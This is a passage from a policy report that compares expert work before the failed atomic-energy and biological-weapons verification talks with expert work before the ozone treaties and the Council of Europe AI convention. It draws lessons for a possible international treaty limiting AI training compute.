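President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the UN commission in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for countries that broke the rules, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The consultants' plan had included no punishments; an illegal plant would serve as a warning and give other countries time to decide what to do.

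The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes at the UN in 1946, and the veto was its main protection. It also objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. The two governments had much the same argument about nuclear tests ten years later.

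Meanwhile, scientists from the commission's member countries, including the Soviet Union, were studying whether control was possible. In their report of 27 September, which the UN catalogues as *Report of the Chairman of the Scientific and Technical Committee* (1946), they found nothing in the available science to suggest that effective control was technologically unfeasible. They did not consider whether it was politically feasible or recommend a particular system.

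The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the scientists' report and adopted its conclusions in the *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946). But the Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the commission voted on its own recommendations that December. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and got no further. By the time the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, the talks had reached an impasse.

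Baruch's demand about the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse, but the original plan might well have failed too. According to EBSCO, the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb and had an extensive spy network inside the American project. Under either version of the plan, it would have had to stop that work and let an international authority run part of its industry while the United States still had bombs. The scientists had shown that control was technically possible, and their governments accepted the finding, but neither side trusted the other enough to go first.

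### Biological weapons and the 21 measures

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In September 1991 its parties set up a group of governmental experts to study possible checks "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group, called VEREX (short for "verification experts"), was open to every party and met four times in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat.

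Permitted work was even harder to tell from prohibited work in biology than in atomic energy. The Biological Weapons Convention allows microbes and toxins for medical, protective and other peaceful purposes, so a laboratory can legally grow anthrax to test a vaccine. Whether possession violates the convention depends on the type of agent, the quantity and the purpose.

VEREX's *Report* (1993) covers 21 measures, 12 to use away from a suspected site and nine to use on it. The group later revised its first list, but that list gives a good idea of the range:

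| Place | Type | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site | Monitoring information | Surveillance of publications; surveillance of legislation; data on transfers and production; sharing information between countries |
| Off-site | Exchanging data | Declarations; notifications |
| Off-site | Remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; ground-based surveillance |
| Off-site | Inspection | Sampling; observation; auditing |
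| On-site | Visits | Exchanges under international arrangements |
| On-site | Inspection | Interviews; visual inspection; identifying key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examinations |
| On-site | Continuous monitoring | Instruments; resident personnel |

The experts judged each measure by six criteria. They looked at how much reliable information it would provide, whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, and whether it could resolve doubts about a country's compliance. They also looked at the equipment and staff it needed, its legal and financial implications, and its effects on research, industry and commercial secrets. One expert introduced each measure, and the whole group then agreed on an evaluation.

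No measure was good enough alone. Some could never distinguish banned from permitted work by themselves, and some needed equipment that was not yet on sale.

The group then considered combining the measures. The 21 measures allow more than two million combinations (2²¹ ≈ 2.1 million), so the group studied five examples. One combined declarations, shared information, satellite surveillance and visual inspections. Another combined five kinds of on-site inspection. The experts found that some measures would work better in combination. For instance, if a country declared what a factory made, inspectors would know what to look for when they visited.

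But the group looked only for this extra effect and did not assess how well any combination would work overall. It stated that the five examples were not proposals for a verification system, because designing one was outside its mandate. Its main conclusion was that "some" of the measures would help strengthen the convention.

It left other matters for later, including which biological agents to list and in what quantities, and how to protect commercial secrets. It did have a little evidence on protecting secrets from two trial inspections, one held by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine factory and the other by the United Kingdom at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three countries reported that inspectors had received access without compromising commercial confidentiality.

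### From report to mandate

In 1991 the convention's parties had also agreed to hold a conference to examine the report if a majority asked for one, so a single government couldn't block it.

The special conference met in 1994 after enough states asked for it. A paper from the BWC Special Conference welcomed the experts' report and described the conference as the first opportunity to add political considerations to it. The conference then created the Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals for strengthening the convention. The second premise held for biological weapons, because an expert report led to a mandate within about a year.

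The mandate was cautious. It required the group to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures", for inclusion, "as appropriate", in a legally binding instrument (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Governments could therefore join the talks without accepting that an agreement would include verification, whereas the test-ban mandate of the same year required negotiators to produce a verifiable treaty. The group also had to draw on the VEREX measures, so the negotiators inherited the experts' list and the issues the experts had not settled.

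### The Ad Hoc Group and the chair's text

The Ad Hoc Group, again chaired by Tóth, negotiated from 1995 to 2001. From 1997 it worked on a "rolling text" of a protocol to the convention. By 2001 that text was 343 pages long and full of brackets.

In late March 2001 Tóth issued his own 218-page version, which offered compromises on the remaining disputes. Under it, countries would declare certain facilities and accept routine visits to some of them, and a new organisation would run the system. The group hoped to finish before the convention's review conference in November.

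George W. Bush had become president two months before Tóth's text appeared, and his administration was reviewing American policy. Brugger's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* reported that the United States had still not announced a position three months after the text's release. When the group met again in July, many delegations endorsed the text. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, reported that some diplomats suspected others of rushing to support it to "score cheap points" before the Americans rejected it.

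On 25 July, the United States said it would not accept the text, did not think amendments could fix it, and no longer supported the approach behind it. The talks collapsed that summer.

### The stated grounds

Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, gave the reasons at length in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

He argued mainly that the protocol would not catch violators. Its approach came from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which works partly because the ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable factories. Countries can declare them all, so an undeclared one is suspicious. But almost any biological facility of reasonable size could make weapons. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they often changed. The protocol would therefore cover a nearly random selection of sites,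 and inspectors would visit a random sample of those.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 100 of them, and receives 10 visits a year. The chance that inspectors visit any particular facility in a given year is 1 in 1,000 (100/10,000 × 10/100). The chance would be lower for a secret weapons laboratory, because a government would avoid putting one in a declared building. According to Mahley, American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce accurate or complete information.

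He also said that the protocol would endanger American defences against biological attack. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks. Declaring all of it would reveal too much to potential attackers, but any exemptions would let other countries hide weapons work.

The remaining objection concerned trade secrets. A factory's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and its equipment layout can reveal how it keeps costs down. Companies could cover sensitive items during a visit, but a rival could then ask what they were hiding.

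The complaints that inspections would reveal too little and too much can both be right. Inspectors could learn a good deal about vaccine production from an honest company, which might show them around a working factory. They could still learn nothing about weapons from a government with a secret weapons programme, because it would show them a clean factory.

### The replies

Defenders of the protocol thought the administration was holding it to the wrong standard, because the alternative was a convention with no checks at all. Two weeks before the rejection, James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, told the House Government Reform Committee (2001) that the text had clear imperfections but that completing it would still make the United States safer.

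The Arms Control Association called the US rejection of the protocol "a stunning mistake". Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had just testified that 13 countries were seeking biological weapons, and the association thought it made little sense to abandon a tool against them. It also cited the text's confidentiality provisions. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments".

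The replies about secrecy were stronger than those about detection. Inspectors had visited real factories in the trials of the early 1990s, and the host governments were satisfied that commercial secrets had stayed safe, but nobody had comparable evidence that the proposed visits would uncover a hidden weapons programme. Leonard's argument did not depend on such evidence, because imperfect checks might still make cheating harder. But they could also make things worse if other governments took an inspection that found nothing as proof of innocence.

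The American rejection may not have been the only obstacle. According to Mahley, one delegation wanted countries that joined the protocol to dissolve their separate export controls on biological equipment and materials, which the United States and its allies would not do. A delegation, possibly the same one, wanted to delete the references to commercial secrets. India's ambassador, Rakesh Sood, said on the day of the rejection that he was confident of concluding a protocol. His optimism is hard to reconcile with the export dispute, which was still unresolved 25 years later.

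### The working group created in 2022

The convention's parties did not seriously return to verification until their 2022 review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over it, said the conference broke "a 21-year-old deadlock" by creating a working group to develop measures to strengthen the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". Verification is one of the group's seven topics, which also include scientific advice, transparency and help for poorer countries.

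The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reprints the decision, which states that the new group does not replace or change the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The 1994 mandate therefore still formally exists, although nobody has negotiated under it since 2001.

The new group works by consensus and had 60 days of meetings over four years. Its parent conference urged it to finish by the end of 2025, if possible. It missed that date, met again in February 2026, and held its ninth session from 17 to 21 August. By the end of that session, delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had not adopted the report, and only a final five-day session remained, scheduled for 7 to 11 December.

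The group was further from success than that percentage suggests. Countries had accepted each paragraph on the assumption that they would later accept the whole, so none of the agreed text counts if the rest fails. The remaining few per cent included some of the hardest disputes. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie describes sanctions and export controls as probably the most challenging issue, with importing and exporting countries divided as they were decades earlier. Russia and Iran had raised objections at recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification.

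Even if delegates agreed to the draft report, it would set up an open-ended working group to discuss verification further, not a verification system. In August, more than 30 years after VEREX reported, delegates were still negotiating what that group could discuss.

The working group's chair opened the August session by mentioning recent reports that AI had helped design viruses not previously seen in nature. VEREX had said many of its measures would need an agreed list of dangerous agents, and such a list would be harder to keep complete if people can create new agents.

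### Three explanations for the failures

One explanation is that the experts left open the central question of whether any combination of measures would detect a secret programme well enough to justify the costs and intrusion. VEREX established only that some measures would help. Mahley's main objection was that no combination would detect a programme well enough, and the VEREX report contained nothing that could refute this. If the experts had tested a complete system, perhaps by hiding a simulated weapons programme among real laboratories, the United States' position would have been harder to defend, or other countries might have learned earlier that it was right.

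But this can't be the whole explanation, because many governments had read the same inconclusive report and were ready to accept the chair's text. The atomic energy case also counts against it. Those talks collapsed even though Lilienthal's board had proposed a complete system and an international committee of scientists had found no technical reason why control should fail. Negotiations can therefore fail even when experts answer the question put to them, though an unanswered question gives a reluctant government a respectable reason to refuse.

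The second explanation is that inspections would have exposed secrets. The trial inspections are the best evidence against it, but there were only two, the governments involved were friendly to one another, and both sites were commercial. Neither trial tested whether inspectors could visit a biodefence laboratory without exposing its work, although biodefence was one of the main American concerns. The trials therefore weaken the objection about commercial secrets much more than the objection about military ones. Secrecy also mattered in 1946, when the Soviet government was unwilling to open its industry to foreigners. A compute treaty would raise similar fears about data centres that do military work.

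The third explanation is a change of government, and the timing seems to support it. The United States had taken part in the biological talks for six years under President Clinton, and it abandoned them six months after Bush took office. Mahley said the American position was "not a new perspective", because American negotiators had raised the same concerns since 1995. The government had an interest in presenting its decision as consistent, but later events partly support his claim. In 2009 the Obama administration, which was much friendlier to arms control, also declined to revive the protocol talks. The presidency changed parties again in 2017 and 2021, and the protocol did not return.

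So doubts about verification probably existed in Washington before Bush and certainly outlasted him. Despite these doubts, the Clinton administration stayed in the talks and tried to shape the text. In 2001, the Bush administration decided that no version of the text would be worth having. A different president might have accepted a weaker protocol or continued the talks for longer, but would still have needed two thirds of the Senate to approve the result.

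Expert groups can do little about this risk, and long negotiations increase it. The Ad Hoc Group's work spanned two American presidential elections, and negotiations on compute that took as long would span at least one. China's government changes less often, but it would have to consider whether the next American president would honour or ratify what the current one had negotiated.

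## Expert work that was followed by a treaty: the ozone layer and the Council of Europe's AI convention

The talks on atomic energy and biological weapons collapsed despite preparatory work by experts, but two other efforts produced treaties. Experts who first met in 1982 drafted a convention on the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments added binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2019 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, set up a committee to study whether AI needed a treaty, and one opened for signature in 2024.

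### Drafting an ozone convention

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the layer.

The governing council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) took up the problem in 1977 and created a committee to coordinate work on it. In 1980 the council recommended that governments reduce their use of two common CFCs. A year later it set up a working group to draft a global convention, according to UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985).

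The group therefore had a mandate to draft a treaty before it first met. This makes the ozone case weak evidence that an expert report produces such a mandate. The earlier committee's work may have helped persuade the council, but some governments already wanted a treaty. Finland, Norway and Sweden brought a draft convention to the first meeting.

That meeting took place in Stockholm in January 1982, with experts from 24 states. Governments had nominated them, but they spoke as individuals and did not commit their governments, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1982). They agreed that some precaution was necessary even though the effects of CFCs were uncertain. But some wanted early international controls, while others thought the evidence justified only better research.

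The experts handled this disagreement by supporting a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves detailed rules to later annexes or protocols. Governments could add controls on a particular chemical once reasonable alternatives existed and scientists had shown that controls were needed. Experts on both sides could accept this structure, and those who doubted the evidence did not have to concede anything about CFCs.

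The group also listed what countries should measure, including ozone at different heights, ultraviolet light at ground level, skin cancer rates, and worldwide CFC production. Some of the production data was commercially confidential.

### The dispute over how to limit CFCs

The working group held four sessions, most of them in two parts, and experts or observers from 50 states attended at least one. By January 1985 it had agreed on a draft convention, with reservations about a few articles, but not on a protocol to control CFCs.

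The United States and several allies, known as the Toronto group, proposed a protocol that let countries choose among ways to reduce emissions. The American expert emphasised spray cans, where CFCs were easiest to replace. He said that some models now predicted a sudden and irreversible loss of ozone once chlorine reached a critical level, so waiting for certainty would be dangerous.

The European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU, proposed capping each country's capacity to produce CFCs. The American expert objected that capacity was well above actual production. If factories could make 100,000 tonnes a year and were making 70,000, for example, output could grow by 43 per cent before the cap had any effect. The cap would also leave imports and exports unrestricted.

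The European expert's reply was also sound. Only a cap would limit the total, because growth in refrigeration and other uses could eventually cancel out cuts to CFCs in spray cans.

Each side proposed roughly what it had already done at home. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and the EEC had capped its production capacity in 1980. The American expert openly presented it as an advantage that his plan rewarded past reductions. More atmospheric research could show how much chlorine each plan would allow, but not whose industry should bear the cost.

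Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985 without any limit on CFCs. The treaty encouraged cooperation in research, monitoring of the ozone layer and of CFC production, and the sharing of information, according to Turkey's Directorate of Climate Change (*Vienna Convention*). The conference asked UNEP to continue work on a protocol, aiming to adopt one in 1987.

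### From Vienna to Montreal

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. Newspapers soon called this the ozone hole. A United Nations handbook (2018) credits discoveries about the ozone layer, including the one above Antarctica, with prompting both the convention and its protocol. But the Antarctic report came too late to have prompted the convention, which governments had already adopted.

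The ozone hole probably made governments more willing to accept the protocol. But when they signed it in September 1987, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, and the models negotiators used had not predicted it.

UNEP sponsored workshops in Rome in May 1986 and in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. Officials, researchers, companies and environmental groups compared data on CFC use and the likely effects of different controls. Because the workshops were informal, participants could discuss the options without defending a national position. Formal negotiations resumed in December and took nine months.

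The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993, and cut it by 50 per cent from mid-1998. Developing countries that used little could delay these limits by ten years. The United States had wanted an eventual cut of about 95 per cent, and the EEC had at first offered little more than a freeze. Negotiators chose 50 per cent because both sides could accept it, although no atmospheric model showed that it was the right figure.

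### What the experts settled

The protocol treats the five CFCs as one group and weights each by how much ozone it destroys. CFC-11, the reference gas, has a weight of 1, CFC-12 also has a weight of 1, and CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8. For each gas, a country calculates:

consumption = production + imports − exports

It then multiplies each result by the gas's weight and adds them up. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-12, exports 20 of them, and also makes 50 tonnes of CFC-113 for its own use. Its total is (80 × 1) + (50 × 0.8) = 120 tonnes.

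The weights let a country decide which gases to cut first without weakening the overall limit. The formula also addressed the American complaint about trade, since a country could not get around its consumption limit by importing more. Atmospheric scientists could supply the weights because each gas's relative damage was less uncertain than the total damage. The MIRI draft's conversion to 16-bit operations would serve a similar purpose for training compute.

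### Substitutes and trade restrictions

Industry had reasons to accept limits on CFCs. In 1982 the working group's experts heard that alternative technologies existed, at varying cost. Spray cans could use other propellants, but companies still had to develop or scale up replacements for refrigerators and electronics. They had little reason to invest in these while CFCs were cheap and legal.

In September 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced its support for international limits. It could expect to sell the replacements, and a treaty would put its foreign competitors under the same restrictions that DuPont would face under any new American law. Substitutes therefore made it easier to negotiate the protocol, which then gave companies a market for more of them.

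Training compute has no equivalent replacement. A refrigerator can use a different gas that keeps food cold and spares the ozone layer. Better algorithms can replace some of the compute used to train a model, but they produce the same capable model that a compute treaty would be meant to prevent or delay. AI companies would therefore lose much more under a strict limit on compute than chemical companies lost under the Montreal Protocol.

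Trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside the protocol. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled gases from non-parties within a year of its entry into force, so a country that refused to join would lose customers. It would also gradually lose suppliers, because from 1993 parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating their own consumption.

The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, less than 16 months after signature. It required ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. This rule avoided the veto that the test-ban treaty later gave each of 44 named states. A similar rule for compute would count AI chips, but any country with more than a third of them could still keep the treaty out of force.

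Despite the trade restrictions, China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries pay for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

### Tightening the limits

The first protocol was too weak to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. But it required the parties to review their controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, with advice from expert panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics.

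By the time the first panels reported in 1989, scientists had linked the ozone hole to CFCs. The technology panel, which included engineers from the affected industries, found that companies could replace nearly all CFCs by 2000. Governments now had evidence that a complete phase-out was necessary and feasible, and they agreed to one in 1990.

| Agreement | Limit on CFCs in developed countries |
|---|---|
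| Vienna, 1985 | None |
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level, then a 50% cut from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 |

The parties could move quickly because the protocol distinguishes adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes the limits on a gas already covered and binds every party without a new ratification. If consensus fails, a large enough majority can adopt it. Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

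Ozone is the best case for continuing expert work after governments have signed a treaty. The panels advised governments that had already accepted limits and could tighten them without negotiating a new treaty. According to the United Nations, the ozone layer should recover by around the middle of the century.

Other framework treaties have been harder to tighten. The UN climate convention of 1992 also began with general duties and regular scientific advice. Its Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on emissions for developed countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada later withdrew. Fossil fuels were much more important to their economies than CFCs had been, and starting with a framework treaty did not make cutting emissions less expensive.

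### A committee on AI

The Council of Europe has 46 member states but can open its treaties to non-members. In September 2019 it created the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to advise on whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) used documents and interviews with participants to reconstruct what followed.

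CAHAI was less independent than the word "expert" might suggest, because representatives of member states made the formal decisions. Observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan took part alongside companies, academics and campaign groups, who could submit papers and join working groups.

In December 2020 CAHAI published a feasibility study and a survey of AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In the feasibility study, it considered non-binding rules and updates to existing treaties, but argued for a new binding convention. Respondents to a 2021 consultation broadly supported a binding convention, but disagreed about whether to regulate companies directly and how strictly to monitor compliance. In December 2021 CAHAI published a list of possible elements for a legal framework, much of which reappeared in the eventual treaty.

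The Council then replaced CAHAI with a Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which had a mandate to negotiate. The change took almost no time, and many of the same governments took part in both.

| Step | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Study by CAHAI | September 2019 to December 2021 | 27 months |
| Negotiation by the CAI | January 2022 to March 2024 | 26 months |
| Adoption and preparation for signature | March to September 2024 | 6 months |
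| Wait for entry into force | From September 2024 | 27 months so far, as of December 2026 |

Serious negotiations began in spring 2023 and took only about a year. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, had delayed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022. It was also working on the EU's own AI Act and did not want the two texts to conflict.

The CAHAI case is better evidence than the ozone case that expert work can lead to a negotiating mandate. CAHAI could have recommended a non-binding instrument but recommended a binding one, and the Council followed its advice. But the Council had created CAHAI to consider a legal framework, so its members were probably open to the idea from the start.

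### Companies and national security

CAHAI's consultation had revealed a disagreement over whether the treaty should cover private companies, but had not resolved it. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and to let states opt out. The United States would accept binding rules for public authorities, and for companies acting on their behalf, but not for the private sector generally. Congress had not agreed on AI legislation, and American negotiators did not want to promise more than existing law allowed. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

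The Americans largely got what they wanted. For other private activities, each party must address the risks but can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice. In the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway declares that it will apply the obligations to private actors, and the EU says it will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures.

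The positions were reversed on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, partly to make it harder for governments that use AI to violate human rights to join while exempting their security services. EU governments, which had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, did not let the Commission include it in the treaty, and the United States gave way.

The final text exempts activities that protect national security interests, on the understanding that they comply with international law. It also exempts national defence, as well as research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption is particularly relevant to compute because developers train a model before they release it.

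Campaign groups had asked for bans on unacceptable uses of AI, independent oversight, and rules that applied from the start of development. Governments kept the campaigners out of the group that drafted the convention, but the campaigners did win a requirement to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States must also give people ways to challenge harmful decisions.

CAHAI therefore led to the first binding text on AI. The text does not limit training compute or provide for counting chips or inspecting data centres. It also exempts national security, where a compute treaty would face some of its hardest problems. The case is good evidence that an expert group can help governments agree to apply existing principles to AI, but much weaker evidence that one could help them agree to stop a large training run.

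### Signatures without entry into force

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait, according to LexBlog.

By 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the AI convention, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needed at least three ratifications from member states and one more from any signatory. Even if all four had arrived the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before February 2027, so it was still not in force in December 2026.

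In a leaflet, the Council of Europe counts all G7 members among the signatories of its AI convention, although France, Germany and Italy have signed only through the EU. China, India and Russia did not take part in the negotiations. The Berlin research institute GPPi (2026) considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump.

The delay is not unusual so far. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime needed the same number of ratifications and took about 31 months to enter into force, from November 2001 to July 2004. Hoxtell still expected the AI convention to reach the required number.

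Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian account of work by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests why governments hesitate to ratify. Ratification needs domestic approval and would also create a conference of the parties, which would interpret the treaty and follow how states apply it. A government that signs without ratifying can claim credit for supporting the treaty without accepting most of its duties.

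### Whether weak content explains the agreement

The exemptions are a large part of why governments adopted the text. American negotiators said they could not sign without the compromise on companies, and the Commission could not agree to rules on national security. Many EU governments also preferred a flexible treaty with more members to a strict one with few.

Companies evidently did not expect the treaty to burden them much. According to Hoxtell, far fewer of their representatives attended the committee's full meetings after a consolidated draft appeared in July 2023. American companies saw that the treaty would impose no direct obligations on them, and companies in the EU would have to follow the AI Act anyway.

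Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the Council of Europe setting also affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors. The Council's human rights treaties mainly impose duties on governments, so it was natural to start with what public authorities do. A forum for arms control or trade might have produced a different text, though it would probably still have had to satisfy the United States and the EU on the same two points.

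Weak obligations have done less to secure ratifications than signatures. Concessions that persuade a government to sign can also leave it with little reason to ratify. The EU, the only participant to ratify so far, already had the AI Act and had to change very little. Other governments may not want to spend much parliamentary time on a treaty that has modest benefits and that the conference of the parties could make stricter later.

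The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* argues that the exemptions are a bad sign for a binding treaty at the United Nations. Governments that broadly agree on democracy and human rights could not agree to cover companies and national security, so adding China and Russia would probably make a general AI treaty even harder to agree on. The Montreal Protocol shows that a UN body can produce strong rules on a narrower subject, but its negotiators were regulating a few gases for which replacements were already being developed.

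A compute treaty would limit almost nothing if it made the same concessions and exempted private and military training runs. Private companies carry out the largest runs, and governments would be most suspicious of secret military ones.

### Adding limits to the AI convention later

Once the AI convention is in force, its parties could in principle tighten it through protocols or amendments, as happened with the ozone treaties. But ozone negotiators were already working on a CFC protocol when they finished their convention, and they had a deadline for the protocol. Nobody is drafting a compute protocol to the AI convention. China would also have to join a treaty that it did not help to write, and the parties would have to agree that the convention's exemptions did not apply to the protocol.

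A separate framework treaty on compute might follow the ozone model more closely. It could begin by requiring states to report their chips and large training runs, then add limits once the parties had agreed how to measure compute. The Montreal Protocol set its cuts against a 1986 baseline, so governments needed figures for that year to check whether anyone had met the target. Reporting under a compute framework could provide a similar baseline, but only if states included their military data centres.

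## Do expert groups cause treaties, or only precede them?

Expert work came before the ozone treaties and the Council of Europe's AI convention, but it also came before the failed talks on atomic energy and biological weapons. The fact that a treaty followed expert reports is therefore not enough to show that the experts helped cause it. They helped cause it only if the treaty would have been less likely, later or weaker without them.

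### Eight precedents compared

In this table, a mandate is a decision to negotiate or, for atomic energy, to draft proposals.

| Subject | Expert work began | Main reports | Mandate | Text | In force | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 1946 | 1946 | 1946 | None | No | Plan before the Security Council |
| Nuclear tests (Geneva conference) | 1958 | 1958 | 1958 | 1963, without underground tests | 1963 | Entry into force |
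| Nuclear tests (seismologists) | 1976 | Several by 1996 | 1994 | 1996 | No | Ratification by 179 states |
| Ozone layer | 1977 | 1985 | 1981 | 1985 and 1987 | 1989 (protocol) | Entry into force, then tighter limits |
| Biological weapons | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | Chair's draft, 2001 | No | Draft text |
| Fissile material | 2014 | 2015 and 2018 | 1995 | None | No | Three weeks of talks in 1998 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2014 | 2019 and 2026 | None to negotiate; one to "elaborate" an instrument, 2026 | None | No | Agreed elements |
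| AI and human rights | 2019 | 2020 and 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | No | Signature, with one ratification |

An expert report doesn't guarantee a treaty. Only two of the eight efforts led to a treaty that is in force, and one of those treaties, the 1963 test ban, left out the underground tests that experts had found hardest to monitor.

The order of events also varies. Governments agreed to negotiate on nuclear tests (both times), biological weapons and AI after hearing from experts. On atomic energy, fissile material and the ozone layer, the mandate to negotiate came before the main reports. Where experts started first, the wait for a mandate ranged from four months to more than 17 years.

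These cases are not enough to calculate a useful success rate. Even if they were a random sample, two successes out of eight would be consistent with a true rate from about 3 to 65 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). They are not a random sample, because historians write about famous treaties and failures. Expert groups whose reports were forgotten are missing, and so are subjects that governments never asked experts to study. The two rows on nuclear tests are also not independent, since the seismologists had learned from the disputes of 1958.

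### Why governments convene experts

Governments may convene experts because they already want a treaty. This is a selection effect, and it can make useless expert groups look effective.

Suppose governments consider treaties on 20 subjects. They are keen on ten of them, and each of these has a 60 per cent chance of ending in a treaty, whether or not experts meet. They are reluctant about the other ten, where the chance is 10 per cent, again regardless of experts. If they convene experts on eight of the keen subjects and two of the reluctant ones, the expected results are:

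- With experts: (8 × 0.6) + (2 × 0.1) = 5 treaties from ten subjects
- Without experts: (2 × 0.6) + (8 × 0.1) = 2 treaties from ten subjects

Treaties appear two and a half times as likely when experts are convened, even though the experts made no difference. The ozone case fits this pattern because the working group already had a mandate to draft a convention when it first met. The Council of Europe's committee partly fits it.

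Governments also convene experts for the opposite reason, to put off a decision or to keep a stalled subject alive. The groups on fissile material, and probably those on autonomous weapons, are examples. Including such groups makes expert groups look less effective than they are. There are too few cases to tell which of the two opposing biases is larger.

A separate event, such as a crisis, can lead to both successful expert work and a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the Cuban missile crisis and the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led rival powers to cooperate quickly. After the Cuban crisis, the Soviet Union and the West moved closer on test-ban inspections. American estimates of Soviet earthquakes had also improved, so it is hard to say how much of the movement came from seismology rather than the crisis.

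According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. An expert group that reported just after a new leader took office could therefore get credit for an agreement the leader wanted anyway.

One way to separate these causes is to look for outcomes that the outside event could not have caused. The end of the Cold War can explain why test-ban talks began in 1994, but not why the treaty's seismic network so closely resembles the one the scientists had designed.

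### Treaties without a multilateral expert group

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments negotiated directly, with advice from their own specialists, and no multilateral expert group had prepared the treaty. It included some of the most intrusive inspections they had ever accepted.

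The same two governments agreed in 1972 to limit defences against ballistic missiles and to cap the number of missile launchers. Fifty years earlier, the great powers had limited their battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty. None of these limits came out of a multilateral expert group.

These cases show that such groups aren't necessary. National experts did much of the preparation, however, so the cases don't show that experts are unnecessary. The cases also involved only a few governments, each with the money to do its own research. In a negotiation among 60 states, most delegations would have no comparable research, so a shared group might matter more.

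The lack of an expert group doesn't seem to explain how long these treaties lasted. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the INF Treaty has also collapsed. But the test-ban treaty, which followed 20 years of expert work, has never entered into force.

### Epistemic communities

The best-known theory of how experts influence international agreements comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on knowledge and power, defines an "epistemic community" as a network of recognised professionals who share four things:

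- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a common policy project

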